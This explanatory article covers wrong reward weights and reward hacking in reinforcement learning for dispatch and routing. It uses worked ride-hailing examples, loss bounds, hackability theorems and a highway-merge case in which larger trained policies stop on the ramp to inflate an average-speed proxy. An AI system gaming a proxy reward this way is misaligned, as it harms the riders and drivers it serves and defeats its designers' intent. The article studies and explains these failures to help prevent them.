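# Wrong objective weights and reward hacking in reinforcement learning for routing and dispatch

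## How several objectives become one reward

Routing means choosing the order of a vehicle's stops and the path between them. Dispatch means choosing who serves each request and when, including which ambulance goes to a call and whether to send a driver now or wait for a better match. Reinforcement learning is one way to automate these choices. A program finds a decision rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator, guided by a numerical score called the reward. The reward has to cover conflicting aims, such as short waits, little driving and few refused orders. Designers usually multiply a measure of each aim by a weight and add the results. If the weights or measures are wrong, training can produce a rule that earns a high reward but serves people badly.

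A restaurant has two riders and two orders, one ready now and the other ready in ten minutes. Both customers live 3 km away and 1 km from each other, and a rider needs five minutes per kilometre. The restaurant can send each order with its own rider as soon as it is ready. Counting from when the food is ready, each customer then waits 15 minutes, for a total of 30, and the riders cover 12 km including the return trips. Or the restaurant can hold the first order and give both to one rider, who delivers the first order first and covers only 7 km. The first customer then waits 25 minutes and the second 20, for a total of 45. Deciding whether to hold the order is dispatch, while routing covers which customer to visit first and which streets to take. Sending the orders separately saves 15 minutes of waiting but adds 5 km of driving, so the choice depends on how many minutes of waiting a kilometre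 is worth.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

A state is all the information the program has at a given moment, including where the riders are, which orders are open and how long each customer has waited. An action is a choice available in that state, such as assigning, holding or refusing an order. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. Each action earns a reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a whole shift, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. The best policy has the highest average return over all the ways orders and traffic might turn out.

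Training is the search for that policy. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe it roughly as repeating two steps, estimating from experience how good the current policy is and then using the estimate to choose a better one. Many current algorithms store the policy in a neural network and adjust the network to make actions with a high "advantage" more likely. An action's advantage is how much better things went after it than predicted.

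### The weighted sum

With k objectives, the usual reward is

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where r₁ to rₖ are the scores on the separate objectives and w₁ to wₖ are their weights. Anything the designer wants to keep small enters with a minus sign. Turning several objectives into one number in this or any other way is scalarisation, and the list of weights is the weight vector. Each weight, in the definition of Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, is the amount that one unit of its objective adds to the total. For the restaurant, let r₁ be minus the minutes waited and r₂ minus the kilometres driven:

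| Plan | Waiting | Driving | Reward with weights 1 and 1 | Reward with weights 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send each order at once | 30 min | 12 km | −42 | −90 |
| One rider takes both | 45 min | 7 km | −52 | −80 |

Holding the order saves 5 km but adds 15 minutes of waiting. The ratio of the two weights is an exchange rate, here the number of minutes of waiting that count the same as one kilometre. The two plans score equally at three minutes per kilometre, so sending each order at once is better with equal weights, and holding is better with a weight of 5 on distance.

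Only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best. Multiplying both weights by ten makes every reward in the table ten times as large but doesn't change which plan is better. The same holds for any number of objectives. If V₁ to Vₖ are a policy's average returns on each objective, its overall score is w₁V₁ + … + wₖVₖ, so multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every policy's score by that number. Roijers and colleagues therefore fix the weights to sum to 1, which leaves k − 1 weights to choose. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) searched by computer for good linear rewards. They tried only weight vectors of length one because, for their agents, this was equivalent to searching all weight vectors.

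The ratios have units, though, and it is easy to get them wrong. Suppose the restaurant's software starts to log waits in seconds and nobody changes the weights of 1 and 5. The waits are now 1,800 and 2,700, the rewards are −1,860 and −2,735, and sending each order at once scores much higher. The exchange rate has dropped from five minutes per kilometre to five seconds. To keep the old preference, the weight on distance would have to rise to 300. Equal weights are therefore not neutral, because they make one unit of one objective worth one unit of another, whatever the units are. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) points to the same problem in robotics, where one reward may add square feet of cleaned floor to kilowatt-hours and newtons. Even a practitioner who knows exactly what matters most cannot choose sensible weights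 without knowing the scale of each reward.

### Why designers add the objectives up

Part of the reason for using a weighted sum is mathematical. If two policies are each better on a different objective, we can't rank them without a formula that combines the objectives. Many formulas would do this, but a weighted sum also suits standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which assume that the return is the sum of the rewards at each step. Weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them gives the same result as adding up each objective's rewards first and weighting the totals, so a problem with several objectives becomes an ordinary problem with one.

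When the formula that combines the objectives is not a weighted sum, adding up the scores of individual steps can give a different result from scoring their combined outcome. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the formula mainly penalises the largest shortfall from a target, here 3 points on each of two objectives. One step earns (0, 3) and the next earns (3, 0). Together they meet the target exactly and score 0, but scored separately they get −1.515 each, for a sum of −3.03. An algorithm that maximises the sum of step scores would therefore not be maximising the score of the combined outcome.

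Weighted sums are also simple, which is why most scalarisation methods in reinforcement learning use them, according to *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a test suite for resource-allocation problems. When every objective has a price, a weighted sum is also the correct way to combine them. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where the weights are the day's prices per kilo. Knox and colleagues propose money as the unit of reward for self-driving cars. But in dispatch, a minute of a customer's waiting time has no market price, so somebody has to choose one.

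In practice, people mostly guess the weights, train the system, look at the result and adjust. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this a semi-blind process. Designers see only the policies that their own guesses produce, and doubling the weight on an objective need not double the outcome. This approach also leaves engineers to settle trade-offs that a government or a company's management should decide. *Integrated Order Dispatching and Routing for Last-Mile Pickup via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of parcel collection, instead treats the weights as settings for managers to adjust, favouring service at peak times and efficiency when capacity is plentiful.

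Guessing the weights is common. Knox and colleagues asked researchers on self-driving cars how they had designed their rewards, and received explanations for eight publications. In all eight cases, the researchers had written a linear reward and then changed its weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably. Automating reward design has not ended this trial and error so far. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes the reward code, and reports that most of the code consists of weighted sums and that later rounds mainly tune the coefficients.

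Researchers disagree about whether a single number can represent everything that matters. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single signal. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that this is not true in general, because a single signal may not represent the utility people attach to several outcomes. Some trade-offs are also impossible to reach with any set of weights, for geometric reasons.

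A designer who wants to avoid the sum can put a limit on an objective, say at most 2% of orders late, so that any policy within the limit ranks above any policy that breaks it. Another option is strict priority among the objectives. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Nguyen, 2018) implements a version in which the first objective earns no further credit beyond a threshold, and policies that reach it are compared on the other objectives. The designer can also compute a set of policies that includes a best one for every weight vector, and choose among them once the prices are known or a person has seen the options. Alternatively, a single policy can take the weights as an input, as in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026).

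### Wrong weight, wrong quantity, wrong scope

The true reward would express what the designer or the public wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes those preferences as too complex to write down exactly, so training uses a proxy reward that approximates them. Reward misspecification occurs when the proxy differs from the true reward in a way that can change which policy is best. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxies. They sort the faults into three kinds and illustrate them with road traffic.

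In misweighting, the proxy contains the right objectives in the wrong proportions. If the true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which stands in for carbon emissions, a proxy that underweights acceleration lets the cars pollute too much. A second kind of fault is to use a different quantity from the intended one, such as average speed instead of commute time. Commute time usually falls as average speed rises, but not always. In the third kind, a fault of scope, the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

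Better tuning can fix a misweighted reward, but it can't fix a reward that uses average speed in place of commute time, or one that includes speeds on highways but not on side streets.

These categories overlap somewhat. Leaving an objective out is arithmetically the same as giving it a weight of zero, although Pan and colleagues class one such omission as a wrong quantity. Double counting also distorts weights, even when nobody changes them. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs. Damage to the car falls under both penalties, so it counts for more than either weight suggests.

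### The two jobs of a weight

A weight reflects what the designer wants, but it also scales the signal that the algorithm learns from. A reward has to train the policy as well as rank the results, and these requirements can conflict. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes rewards that are easy to optimise but badly aligned with the designer's intent, and well-aligned rewards that are too sparse to learn from.

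Collision penalties show the conflict. Knox and colleagues took nine published rewards for self-driving cars and compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. The crash scores higher under seven of the nine, which plainly doesn't reflect anyone's preferences. But a low penalty may help with training, because a heavy one imposed while the car still drives badly may lead the algorithm to settle on never moving. Knox and colleagues argue that the true weight should stay fixed as part of the task, while a temporary training weight starts low and rises to the true value as the driving improves.

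For a limited learner, the best training weights can be very different from the designer's goal. Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird that hunts for worms in three corridors and can see a worm only when standing on it. When rewarded only for eating worms, which was the designer's goal, the bird ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.0060 eaten by a bird that moved at random. The best reward they found put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the bird had not done recently. With it, the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step. In a companion experiment, the advantage disappeared once the bird could plan far enough ahead, so training weights partly make up for the learner's limits.

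Designers often reward means as well as ends to speed up learning (*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, 2025), and the extra terms tend to stay in the reward. Knox and colleagues found such terms in 13 of 19 driving papers. One such term, which rewarded keeping to the centre of the track, stopped a simulated racing car from taking the best line.

The scale of the rewards matters even when every term is a genuine objective. Multiplying all the weights by a thousand doesn't change which policy is best, but it can stop training from finding it: very large advantages make the changes to the policy too aggressive, and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, tiny ones make them vanish. The usual remedy is to subtract the average advantage in a batch and divide by the standard deviation. This removes any factor common to all the weights, but it doesn't stop one objective from dominating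 another within the sum. In *Two is better than one* (2026), on training language models with two rewards, one reward dominated the learning signal roughly tenfold when the two were added before being normalised, so the study normalises each reward first. *GDPO* (2026), also on language models, reports that when one objective is much easier than the rest, training often maximises that one whatever the weights. Neither result comes from dispatch, but many dispatch systems are trained with policy-gradient algorithms of the same family, so the same problems can probably arise there.

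A bad result can therefore come from the ratios between the weights or from their size. *Learning to Dial-a-Ride* (2026) trained a policy for shared electric vehicles with four weights, on energy, waiting, lateness and uncompleted requests. With all four weights at 1, the vehicles served all 100 requests. With the first three at 10 and the last still at 1, the results were worse. Relative to the others, the weight on uncompleted requests had fallen to a tenth, which changed the preference encoded in the reward. But the other three terms had also become ten times larger, and this comparison alone cannot show how much each change contributed.

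Knox and colleagues suggest a test for whether bad behaviour comes from the reward or from training. The designer takes a run in which the policy behaved badly, changes it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and computes the reward for both versions. If the bad run scores higher, the reward is wrong. If it scores lower, the reward ranked the two versions correctly and training failed to find the better policy.

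### What "reward hacking" means

Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward. Authors use the term for two different things.

An agent can exploit a flaw in its reward. In a standard example that Knox and colleagues describe, an agent rewarded for progress towards a goal circles forever, collecting the same reward on each lap. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that, with simulated humanoid robots, a script that hops while facing backwards gets about as much "walking" reward as the trained policies do.

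The term "reward hacking" is also used when a policy does exactly what badly chosen weights reward. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025), a ride-hailing study, trained policies under several fixed ratios between the delay in matching a passenger with a driver and the delay in pickup. Some policies ended with matching waits near zero and others with waits above 1,300 seconds, and the study labels both as reward-hacking behaviour. The very long waits might be failures of training. The near-zero waits look more like the correct result of optimising a reward that gives little weight to anything except fast matching. *Reward Function Design*, an online essay on AI alignment, uses the term just as broadly, for any reward function that rewards behaviour its programmers did not want.

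Knox and colleagues dislike the word "hacking" because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed objective. Their objection is fair when the weights are wrong, because the policy has not exploited a loophole that a monitor could catch, and the fix is to change the relative weights of the objectives.

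## What a wrong weight does to the best policy

Suppose a ride-hailing company can choose between three dispatch policies. Policy A matches each rider at once with any free driver, policy B holds requests for a short time, and policy C holds them longer, until a driver is close by. The table gives the average wait for a match and the average pickup time, which is how long the driver then takes to arrive. The company puts a weight w on the wait and 1 − w on the pickup time, and wants the lowest weighted sum.

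| Policy | Wait | Pickup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 min | 8 min | 8 − 7w |
| B | 3 min | 5 min | 5 − 2w |
| C | 8 min | 4 min | 4 + 4w |

A's cost is w × 1 + (1 − w) × 8, which is 8 − 7w, a straight line in w. Every policy's cost is a straight line in w, because its waits and pickups stay the same when the company changes the weights. The best policy at each w is the one with the lowest line, which is C up to w = 1/6, B from 1/6 to 3/5, and A above 3/5.

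The best policy depends on how much a minute of waiting counts relative to a minute of pickup. Going from B to A saves two minutes of waiting and adds three minutes of pickup, so A is better than B when a minute of waiting counts for more than 1.5 minutes of pickup. Going from B to C saves one minute of pickup and adds five minutes of waiting, so C is better than B only when a minute of waiting counts for less than a fifth of a minute of pickup.

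The lowest achievable cost therefore follows C's line, then B's, then A's, with a corner at each switch. Roijers and colleagues describe the same shape for rewards, where the best policy has the highest line instead of the lowest. A similar shape holds for any number of objectives. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. For any given weights, one of these policies is best, so the shape has finitely many pieces, though a real dispatch problem can have a huge number of them.

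This partly explains why tuning weights by hand is frustrating. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.59 doesn't change the best policy, but going from 0.59 to 0.61 cuts the average wait from three minutes to one and lengthens pickups from five minutes to eight.

### How much a wrong weight can cost

If the true weight on waiting is 0.5, B is the best policy, with a cost of 4. A company that trains with 0.59 still gets B, so it loses nothing. With 0.65 it gets A, whose true cost is 4.5, or 12.5% more than B's. With 0.15 it gets C, whose true cost is 6, or 50% more than B's.

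A general bound on the loss takes two lines to derive. Write w* for the true weight vector, w for the one used in training, and c(w) for the average outcomes of the policy that is best under w. A dot between two vectors means multiplying them item by item and adding the results. The loss, measured with the true weights, is

w*·(c(w) − c(w*))

Since c(w) is the best choice under w, it costs no more than c(w*) under those weights, so w·(c(w) − c(w*)) is zero or negative. Subtracting it from the loss can only leave the total the same or larger, which gives

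w*·(c(w) − c(w*)) ≤ (w* − w)·(c(w) − c(w*))

The loss is at most the error in the weights multiplied by the difference in outcomes. For the company that trains with 0.65, the error in the weights is (−0.15, 0.15) and the outcomes differ by (−2, 3).

| Weight used on waiting | Policy | True loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | A | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | C | 2 | 2.1 |

The gap between the last two columns is the margin by which the wrong policy beats the right one under the wrong weights. With w = 0.15, C beats B by only 0.1, so the bound is nearly exact. At a weight where the best policy switches, the two policies tie and the bound is exact.

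The company can use the bound without knowing the true weights, as long as it knows the most its own could be off by. The waits in the table span seven minutes and the pickups span four, so if the weight on waiting is off by at most 0.05, the loss is at most 0.05 × (7 + 4), or 0.55. Both weight vectors should be on the same scale, for example with each summing to 1, because otherwise the bound counts a harmless rescaling as an error.

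The derivation assumes that training finds the best policy for w. If the trained policy falls short of the best by ε under w, the bound grows by ε. The derivation also assumes that the reward contains the right quantities. If the company cares about travel time but the reward measures average speed, the bound doesn't cover the resulting loss.

### Why the value looks smooth when the policy jumps

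In *Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions in scalarized multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Kusari and How (2019) claim to prove that the best achievable value and the best policy both change smoothly with the weights. If that were right, the best policy would never switch abruptly as the weights change.

According to their theorem, the value has a gradient with respect to the weights whenever the rewards are finite. But the proof only puts an upper limit on how much the value can change when a weight changes, which rules out jumps but still allows corners. In the ride-hailing example, the best policy switches from B to A at w = 0.6. The lowest cost does not jump there, since it approaches 3.8 from both sides, but its slope changes from −2 to −7, so it has no gradient at that point.

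The weaker result, that the value is continuous, is still useful. Kusari and How computed the best values for a small maze under six settings of the penalty for each step, from 0 to −0.5, and used them to predict the values at settings in between. The mean squared error was about 0.000015 at −0.23, but 0.05 at −0.60, which is outside the range they had trained on. Predicting the outcomes this way is riskier. For example, the midpoint between A and B is a wait of two minutes and a pickup of 6.5 minutes, which none of the three policies produces.

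Continuity also explains why the harm from a weight just past a switch depends on the true weight. If the true weight is 0.599 and the company uses 0.601, it gets the wrong policy, but the loss is tiny because A and B are almost equally good. If the true weight is 0.5, using 0.601 causes a 12.5% loss. A designer who plots only the total cost against w will see nothing unusual at 0.6, even though riders' waits fall by two-thirds there.

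### Policies that no weighted sum selects

A, B and C together form a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every possible weight vector. Roijers and colleagues suggest computing such a set in advance for a public transport system that has to buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily, because planning from scratch each day would take too long. They also argue that people find it easier to choose among actual alternatives than to put weights on hypothetical trade-offs.

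Now add a policy D, with a wait of 6 minutes and a pickup of 4.6. Its cost is 4.6 + 1.4w, which is lower than B's only when w is below about 0.12 and lower than C's only when w is above about 0.23. No w meets both conditions, so minimizing a weighted sum of the two measures never selects D. D is still on the Pareto front of the four policies, because none of the other three is at least as good as D on both measures.

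The same thing happens in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023), where a robot trades the length of its path against its distance from two obstacles. A weighted sum found only a few of the many good compromises. The others lie where the Pareto front bends inwards, so no choice of weights can find them.

One reply is that the company doesn't need D, because it can toss a coin before each shift to choose between B and C. Over many shifts the wait averages 5.5 minutes and the pickup 4.5, which beats D on both. Choosing B with any probability between 40% and 60% does at least as well as D. Roijers and colleagues conclude more generally that, if randomising is acceptable and only the averages matter, mixtures of the policies in the convex coverage set are enough, even for preferences that no weighted sum expresses.

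The reply fails when the averages are not what matters. Suppose the table's figures hold on each shift and the company pays a penalty for every shift in which the average wait exceeds seven minutes. D never incurs the penalty, while the coin toss incurs it on half the shifts. The reply also fails if the company can choose only once, or if a regulator requires it to treat identical requests identically.

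How the company randomises matters too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a hallway that can go left or right. If the agent picks a direction at random and keeps to it, it reaches one end, but if it picks at random at every step, it wanders back and forth. Similarly, a dispatcher that tossed a coin between B and C at every request, instead of every shift, would not in general get the average of the two.

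If D is the desired choice, a different formula can select it. Wilde and colleagues multiply each cost by a weight, as before, but score a path by the largest weighted cost instead of the sum, with a small extra term to break ties. With weights of 1/6 on the wait and 1/4.6 on the pickup, D scores 1, B about 1.09, C about 1.33 and A about 1.74, so D wins with the lowest score. This weighted maximum can reach every point on the Pareto front with the same number of weights as the weighted sum. However, finding the best path on a road-like graph under a weighted maximum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases.

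### Leaving an objective out

The most extreme wrong weight is zero. In the example, ignoring the wait leads to C and ignoring the pickup leads to A. The damage is limited because the list is short. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when the optimiser can keep improving its score.

In this model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The proxy includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so lowering one always makes room to raise another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The optimiser moves step by step towards the highest possible proxy score.

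Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Hitting the minimum is not always disastrous, but the second theorem gives two conditions under which it pushes the person's utility below any given level. The minimum of some omitted attribute must be low enough. And for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set, so that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. One state in such a set has the highest proxy score. From there, the optimiser can still score higher by sacrificing some of the omitted attribute, but only by moving to a state outside the set. An optimiser that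 keeps approaching the maximum proxy score must therefore eventually leave the set.

Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are the usual reason the second condition holds. The tenth minute cut from pickup times is worth less to riders than the first, or takes more driver time, while the harm from sacrificing other goals keeps growing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system that has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible utility is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 on each and zero on the other two, for a utility of 14.1. It doesn't push those two below zero, because the square of a negative amount also counts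 towards the limit of 100. The example therefore illustrates the first theorem better than the second, although the paper presents it as meeting the second theorem's conditions.

In dispatch, the harm from omitting a quantity from the reward depends on how bad that quantity can get. A reward that ignores refused orders can at worst lead the system to refuse every order, but waiting times in remote districts can grow without limit if the reward ignores them. The loss bound reflects this difference because it multiplies the error in a weight by the change in the outcome, which can be large when the reward doesn't limit it.

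One remedy that follows from the model is to make the optimiser keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, provided the proxy values the included attributes correctly at that starting point. In dispatch, this would mean fixing the refusal rate at its present level while optimising the rest. This is difficult because someone has to know which attributes to hold fixed.

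Alternatively, the designer can revise the proxy as conditions change, always including the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. If the steps are small enough, utility is guaranteed to improve until the best omitted attribute is worth as much as those in the proxy. This guarantee requires an optimiser that doesn't waste resources. Without that assumption, the safest course in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. The designer can also combine both remedies by putting the most and least valuable attributes in the proxy at each round and holding the others fixed, which leads to the best achievable state.

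### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A designer might want a reward that is wrong but safe, meaning that a policy that scores higher on it is never worse under the true objective. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable on a set of policies if they rank some pair of those policies in opposite order. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a reversal.

Their example is a cleaning robot with a weight for each room. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, equal weights are unhackable, because they never reverse a true preference between two sets of rooms. If the kitchen is worth 3, equal weights are hackable, because they rank cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen (true value 3).

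The same test applies to the ride-hailing weights. The order from best to worst is B, A, C under both the true weight of 0.5 and the wrong weight of 0.59, so the wrong weight is unhackable on these three policies. Suppose the company can also run B on 90% of shifts and C on 10%, which gives an average wait of 3.5 minutes and a pickup of 4.9. Under the true weights, this mixture has a weighted sum of 4.2, which is better than A's 4.5. Under the wrong weights, its sum is 4.07, which is worse than A's 3.87. The two weightings are now hackable, although B is still the best policy under both.

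This is an instance of a general theorem. When all policies are allowed, including randomised ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. For policies that can pick a rule at random and keep to it, the proof works much like the example. Some mixture of a best policy and a worst one, here B and C, is exactly as good as A. That mixture contains 25% C under the true weights and about 2% under the wrong ones. Any mixture with a share of C between these two is better than A under one weighting and worse under the other. To avoid such a reversal, the two percentages must agree for every policy, and then the two rewards rank all policies identically.

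Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that depend only on the current state, using the fact that a policy's return is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score almost the highest proxy reward, or only those that almost never randomise, because both sets contain enough neighbouring policies.

With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy usually exists. It can be constructed by gradually changing the true reward until two policies tie, just before they would swap places. In the example this happens at w = 0.6, where A and B tie and C is still worst, so no pair has reversed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement of this theorem. The policies' visit counts, which record how often they take each action in each state, must not all lie on one line.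 If they do, any two rewards that distinguish between the policies rank them in either the same order or the opposite order.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the idea from wrong rewards to wrong simulators. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real world, even with the correct reward. On large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable unless the simulator ranks all policies correctly or ranks them all equally. Unlike with wrong rewards, a finite list of policies does not guarantee a safe alternative. Dispatch systems usually train in simulators, so wrong travel times could cause the same kind of reversal as wrong weights. However, the paper does find a planning horizon short enough to keep such reversals within a chosen tolerance.

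By the definition of hackability, almost any misweighting is hackable when policies can randomise, including the change from 0.5 to 0.59 that did the company no harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard too restrictive and bases its own definition on correlation. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition counts reversals between policies that training may never visit, and it ignores how large those reversals are. The loss bound is more useful to a designer who wants to know how much harm a wrong weight will do.

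### How more training can make things worse

The loss bound compares finished policies, but training may pass through a better policy before ending at a worse one. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it geometrically.

They describe each policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, so it is linear in the frequencies. The achievable lists form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward is a direction in the same space, and training moves the policy as far as possible in that direction. The difference between the proxy and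 the true reward is then the angle between their directions, after removing any part of the rewards that can't affect how policies rank. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Plotting waits against pickups in the ride-hailing example shows the mechanism in two dimensions. A, B and C are the corners of a triangle, and their mixtures fill it. Training uses the wrong weight of 0.65, which gives a weight vector only about 17 degrees from the true one. It starts from an equal mixture of the three, with a true cost of 4.83. The policy first moves straight across the triangle in the direction that improves the proxy and reaches the edge between A and B very close to B, where the true cost is down to 4.02. After that, the proxy can improve only if the policy moves along the edge towards A, which raises the true cost to 4.5.

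In general, if the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the polytope, the true reward rises at first. Each time the path reaches a new face it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This is more likely when the angle is large and training is longer.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the effect is by generating many small problems, including grids, trees and random environments, with pairs of random rewards blended in different proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often the effect would occur with a dispatch reward whose weights an engineer had tuned.

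They also derive a rule for stopping early. Let θ be an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop at the first step where

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector)

The proxy improves as fast as it can per unit of distance while the policy moves freely, and more slowly once a face forces the path to turn. When the rate falls below the limit, the next step would make some reward within θ of the proxy worse, and that reward might be the true one. In the triangle, sliding along the edge improves the proxy at only 9% of the original rate. The limit is the sine of 17 degrees, or about 29% of the original rate, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true cost is 4.02.

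The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but it is cautious, and in many cases further training would have helped. On average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It also needs a reliable θ, because the guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger. A company that is fairly sure its weights are nearly right may well do better to train to the end and accept the loss bound.

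*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes a broader case for limiting optimisation. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable optimiser produces catastrophic results with almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable results. The argument depends on the optimiser having a vast range of possible strategies. A dispatcher that can only assign, hold or refuse orders has far fewer, so the catastrophic conclusion probably doesn't apply to it.

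### Telling a wrong weight from failed training

Like Knox and colleagues' comparison of a bad run with a corrected one, cross-evaluation can help to tell a wrong reward from failed training. It scores a policy trained under one weight vector by another. The table does this for three weights on waiting, assuming that training succeeded each time.

| Trained with | Policy | Cost at 0.15 | Cost at 0.5 | Cost at 0.65 |
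|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | C | 4.60 | 6.00 | 6.60 |
| 0.5 | B | 4.70 | 4.00 | 3.70 |
| 0.65 | A | 6.95 | 4.50 | 3.45 |

Each policy has the lowest cost in the column for its own weight, as it should. Suppose training with 0.65 had instead produced a policy with a wait of 2 minutes and a pickup of 8, for a cost of 4.1 at that weight. B has a cost of only 3.7 at 0.65, even though the company trained it for a different weight. Training would then have failed, whether or not 0.65 is the right weight, because it missed a better policy for that weight.

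The comparison should test all policies on the same simulated orders, with enough orders that chance is unlikely to determine the result. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a better policy may exist that nobody has trained.

The two faults can also hide each other. If training with 0.65 had stalled at B, the company would have had the best possible policy for its true weight of 0.5, despite using the wrong weight and failing to train fully. Improving the algorithm would then have made the service worse. Pan and colleagues' faulty proxies are dangerous for the same reason, since a weak optimiser may not reach the behaviour that scores highest under a faulty reward.

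Cross-evaluation would help explain why raising three of the four weights to 10 led to worse results for the shared electric vehicles. The policy trained with all weights at 1 could be scored with the new weights. If it scored higher than the policy trained with the new weights, the larger weights had disrupted training. If it scored lower, the worse service at least partly reflected the changed preferences.

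The columns are also useful when nobody knows which of the three weights in the table is the true one. Compared with the best policy for the true weight, A could lose as much as 2.35 and C as much as 3.15, while B loses at most 0.25.

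## Merging onto a highway: rewarding speed instead of travel time

In the ride-hailing example, a wrong weight could at worst lead to the least suitable of three workable policies. Putting the wrong quantity in the reward can do far more damage. Pan and colleagues built a simulated highway merge in which the reward includes the average speed of all the cars instead of commute time. Several later studies have reused this simulation to test remedies.

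Cars drive along a straight highway while others try to join from an on-ramp. Most cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely accepted approximation of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. A trained policy drives the rest, choosing how hard each car accelerates or brakes based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

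*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the reward weights for its version of this environment. The true and proxy rewards both give a weight of 1 to acceleration and 0.1 to headway, the gap between cars. The third term also has a weight of 1 in both, but it is commute time in the true reward and speed in the proxy, so the proxy's only fault is the quantity it uses.

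### Why stopping a car raises the average speed

Rewarding average speed can favour a car that stops on the ramp over one that merges. Suppose, for illustration, that 19 cars are on the highway and one trained car is on the ramp. If it merges, the others brake to make room, and all 20 cars average 27 metres per second. If it stops, its speed is zero and the other 19 drive at 30, for an average of 28.5. Stopping lowers the average by 5% from 30, so it scores higher whenever merging would lower it by more. With more cars on the highway, a smaller slowdown is enough to make stopping score higher.

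Merging is better when measured by commute time. Over 2.7 km, each car needs 100 seconds if the trained car merges. If it stops, the other 19 need 90 seconds each, which saves 190 seconds in total. Once the stopped car is more than 190 seconds late, the average commute is longer than with a merge, and it keeps growing until the car moves. The average speed stays at 28.5 m/s however long the car waits, because its speed can't fall below zero. Any cars stuck behind it on the ramp add to the delay.

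The acceleration term probably doesn't help. A stationary car doesn't accelerate, and the highway drivers no longer have to brake for it.

### Larger networks stopped, smaller ones merged

Pan and colleagues trained neural network policies whose parameter counts varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment. In the merging task, the smaller networks learned to join the highway, slowing the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop on the ramp. At that size, the proxy reward rose quickly and the true reward dropped. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition.

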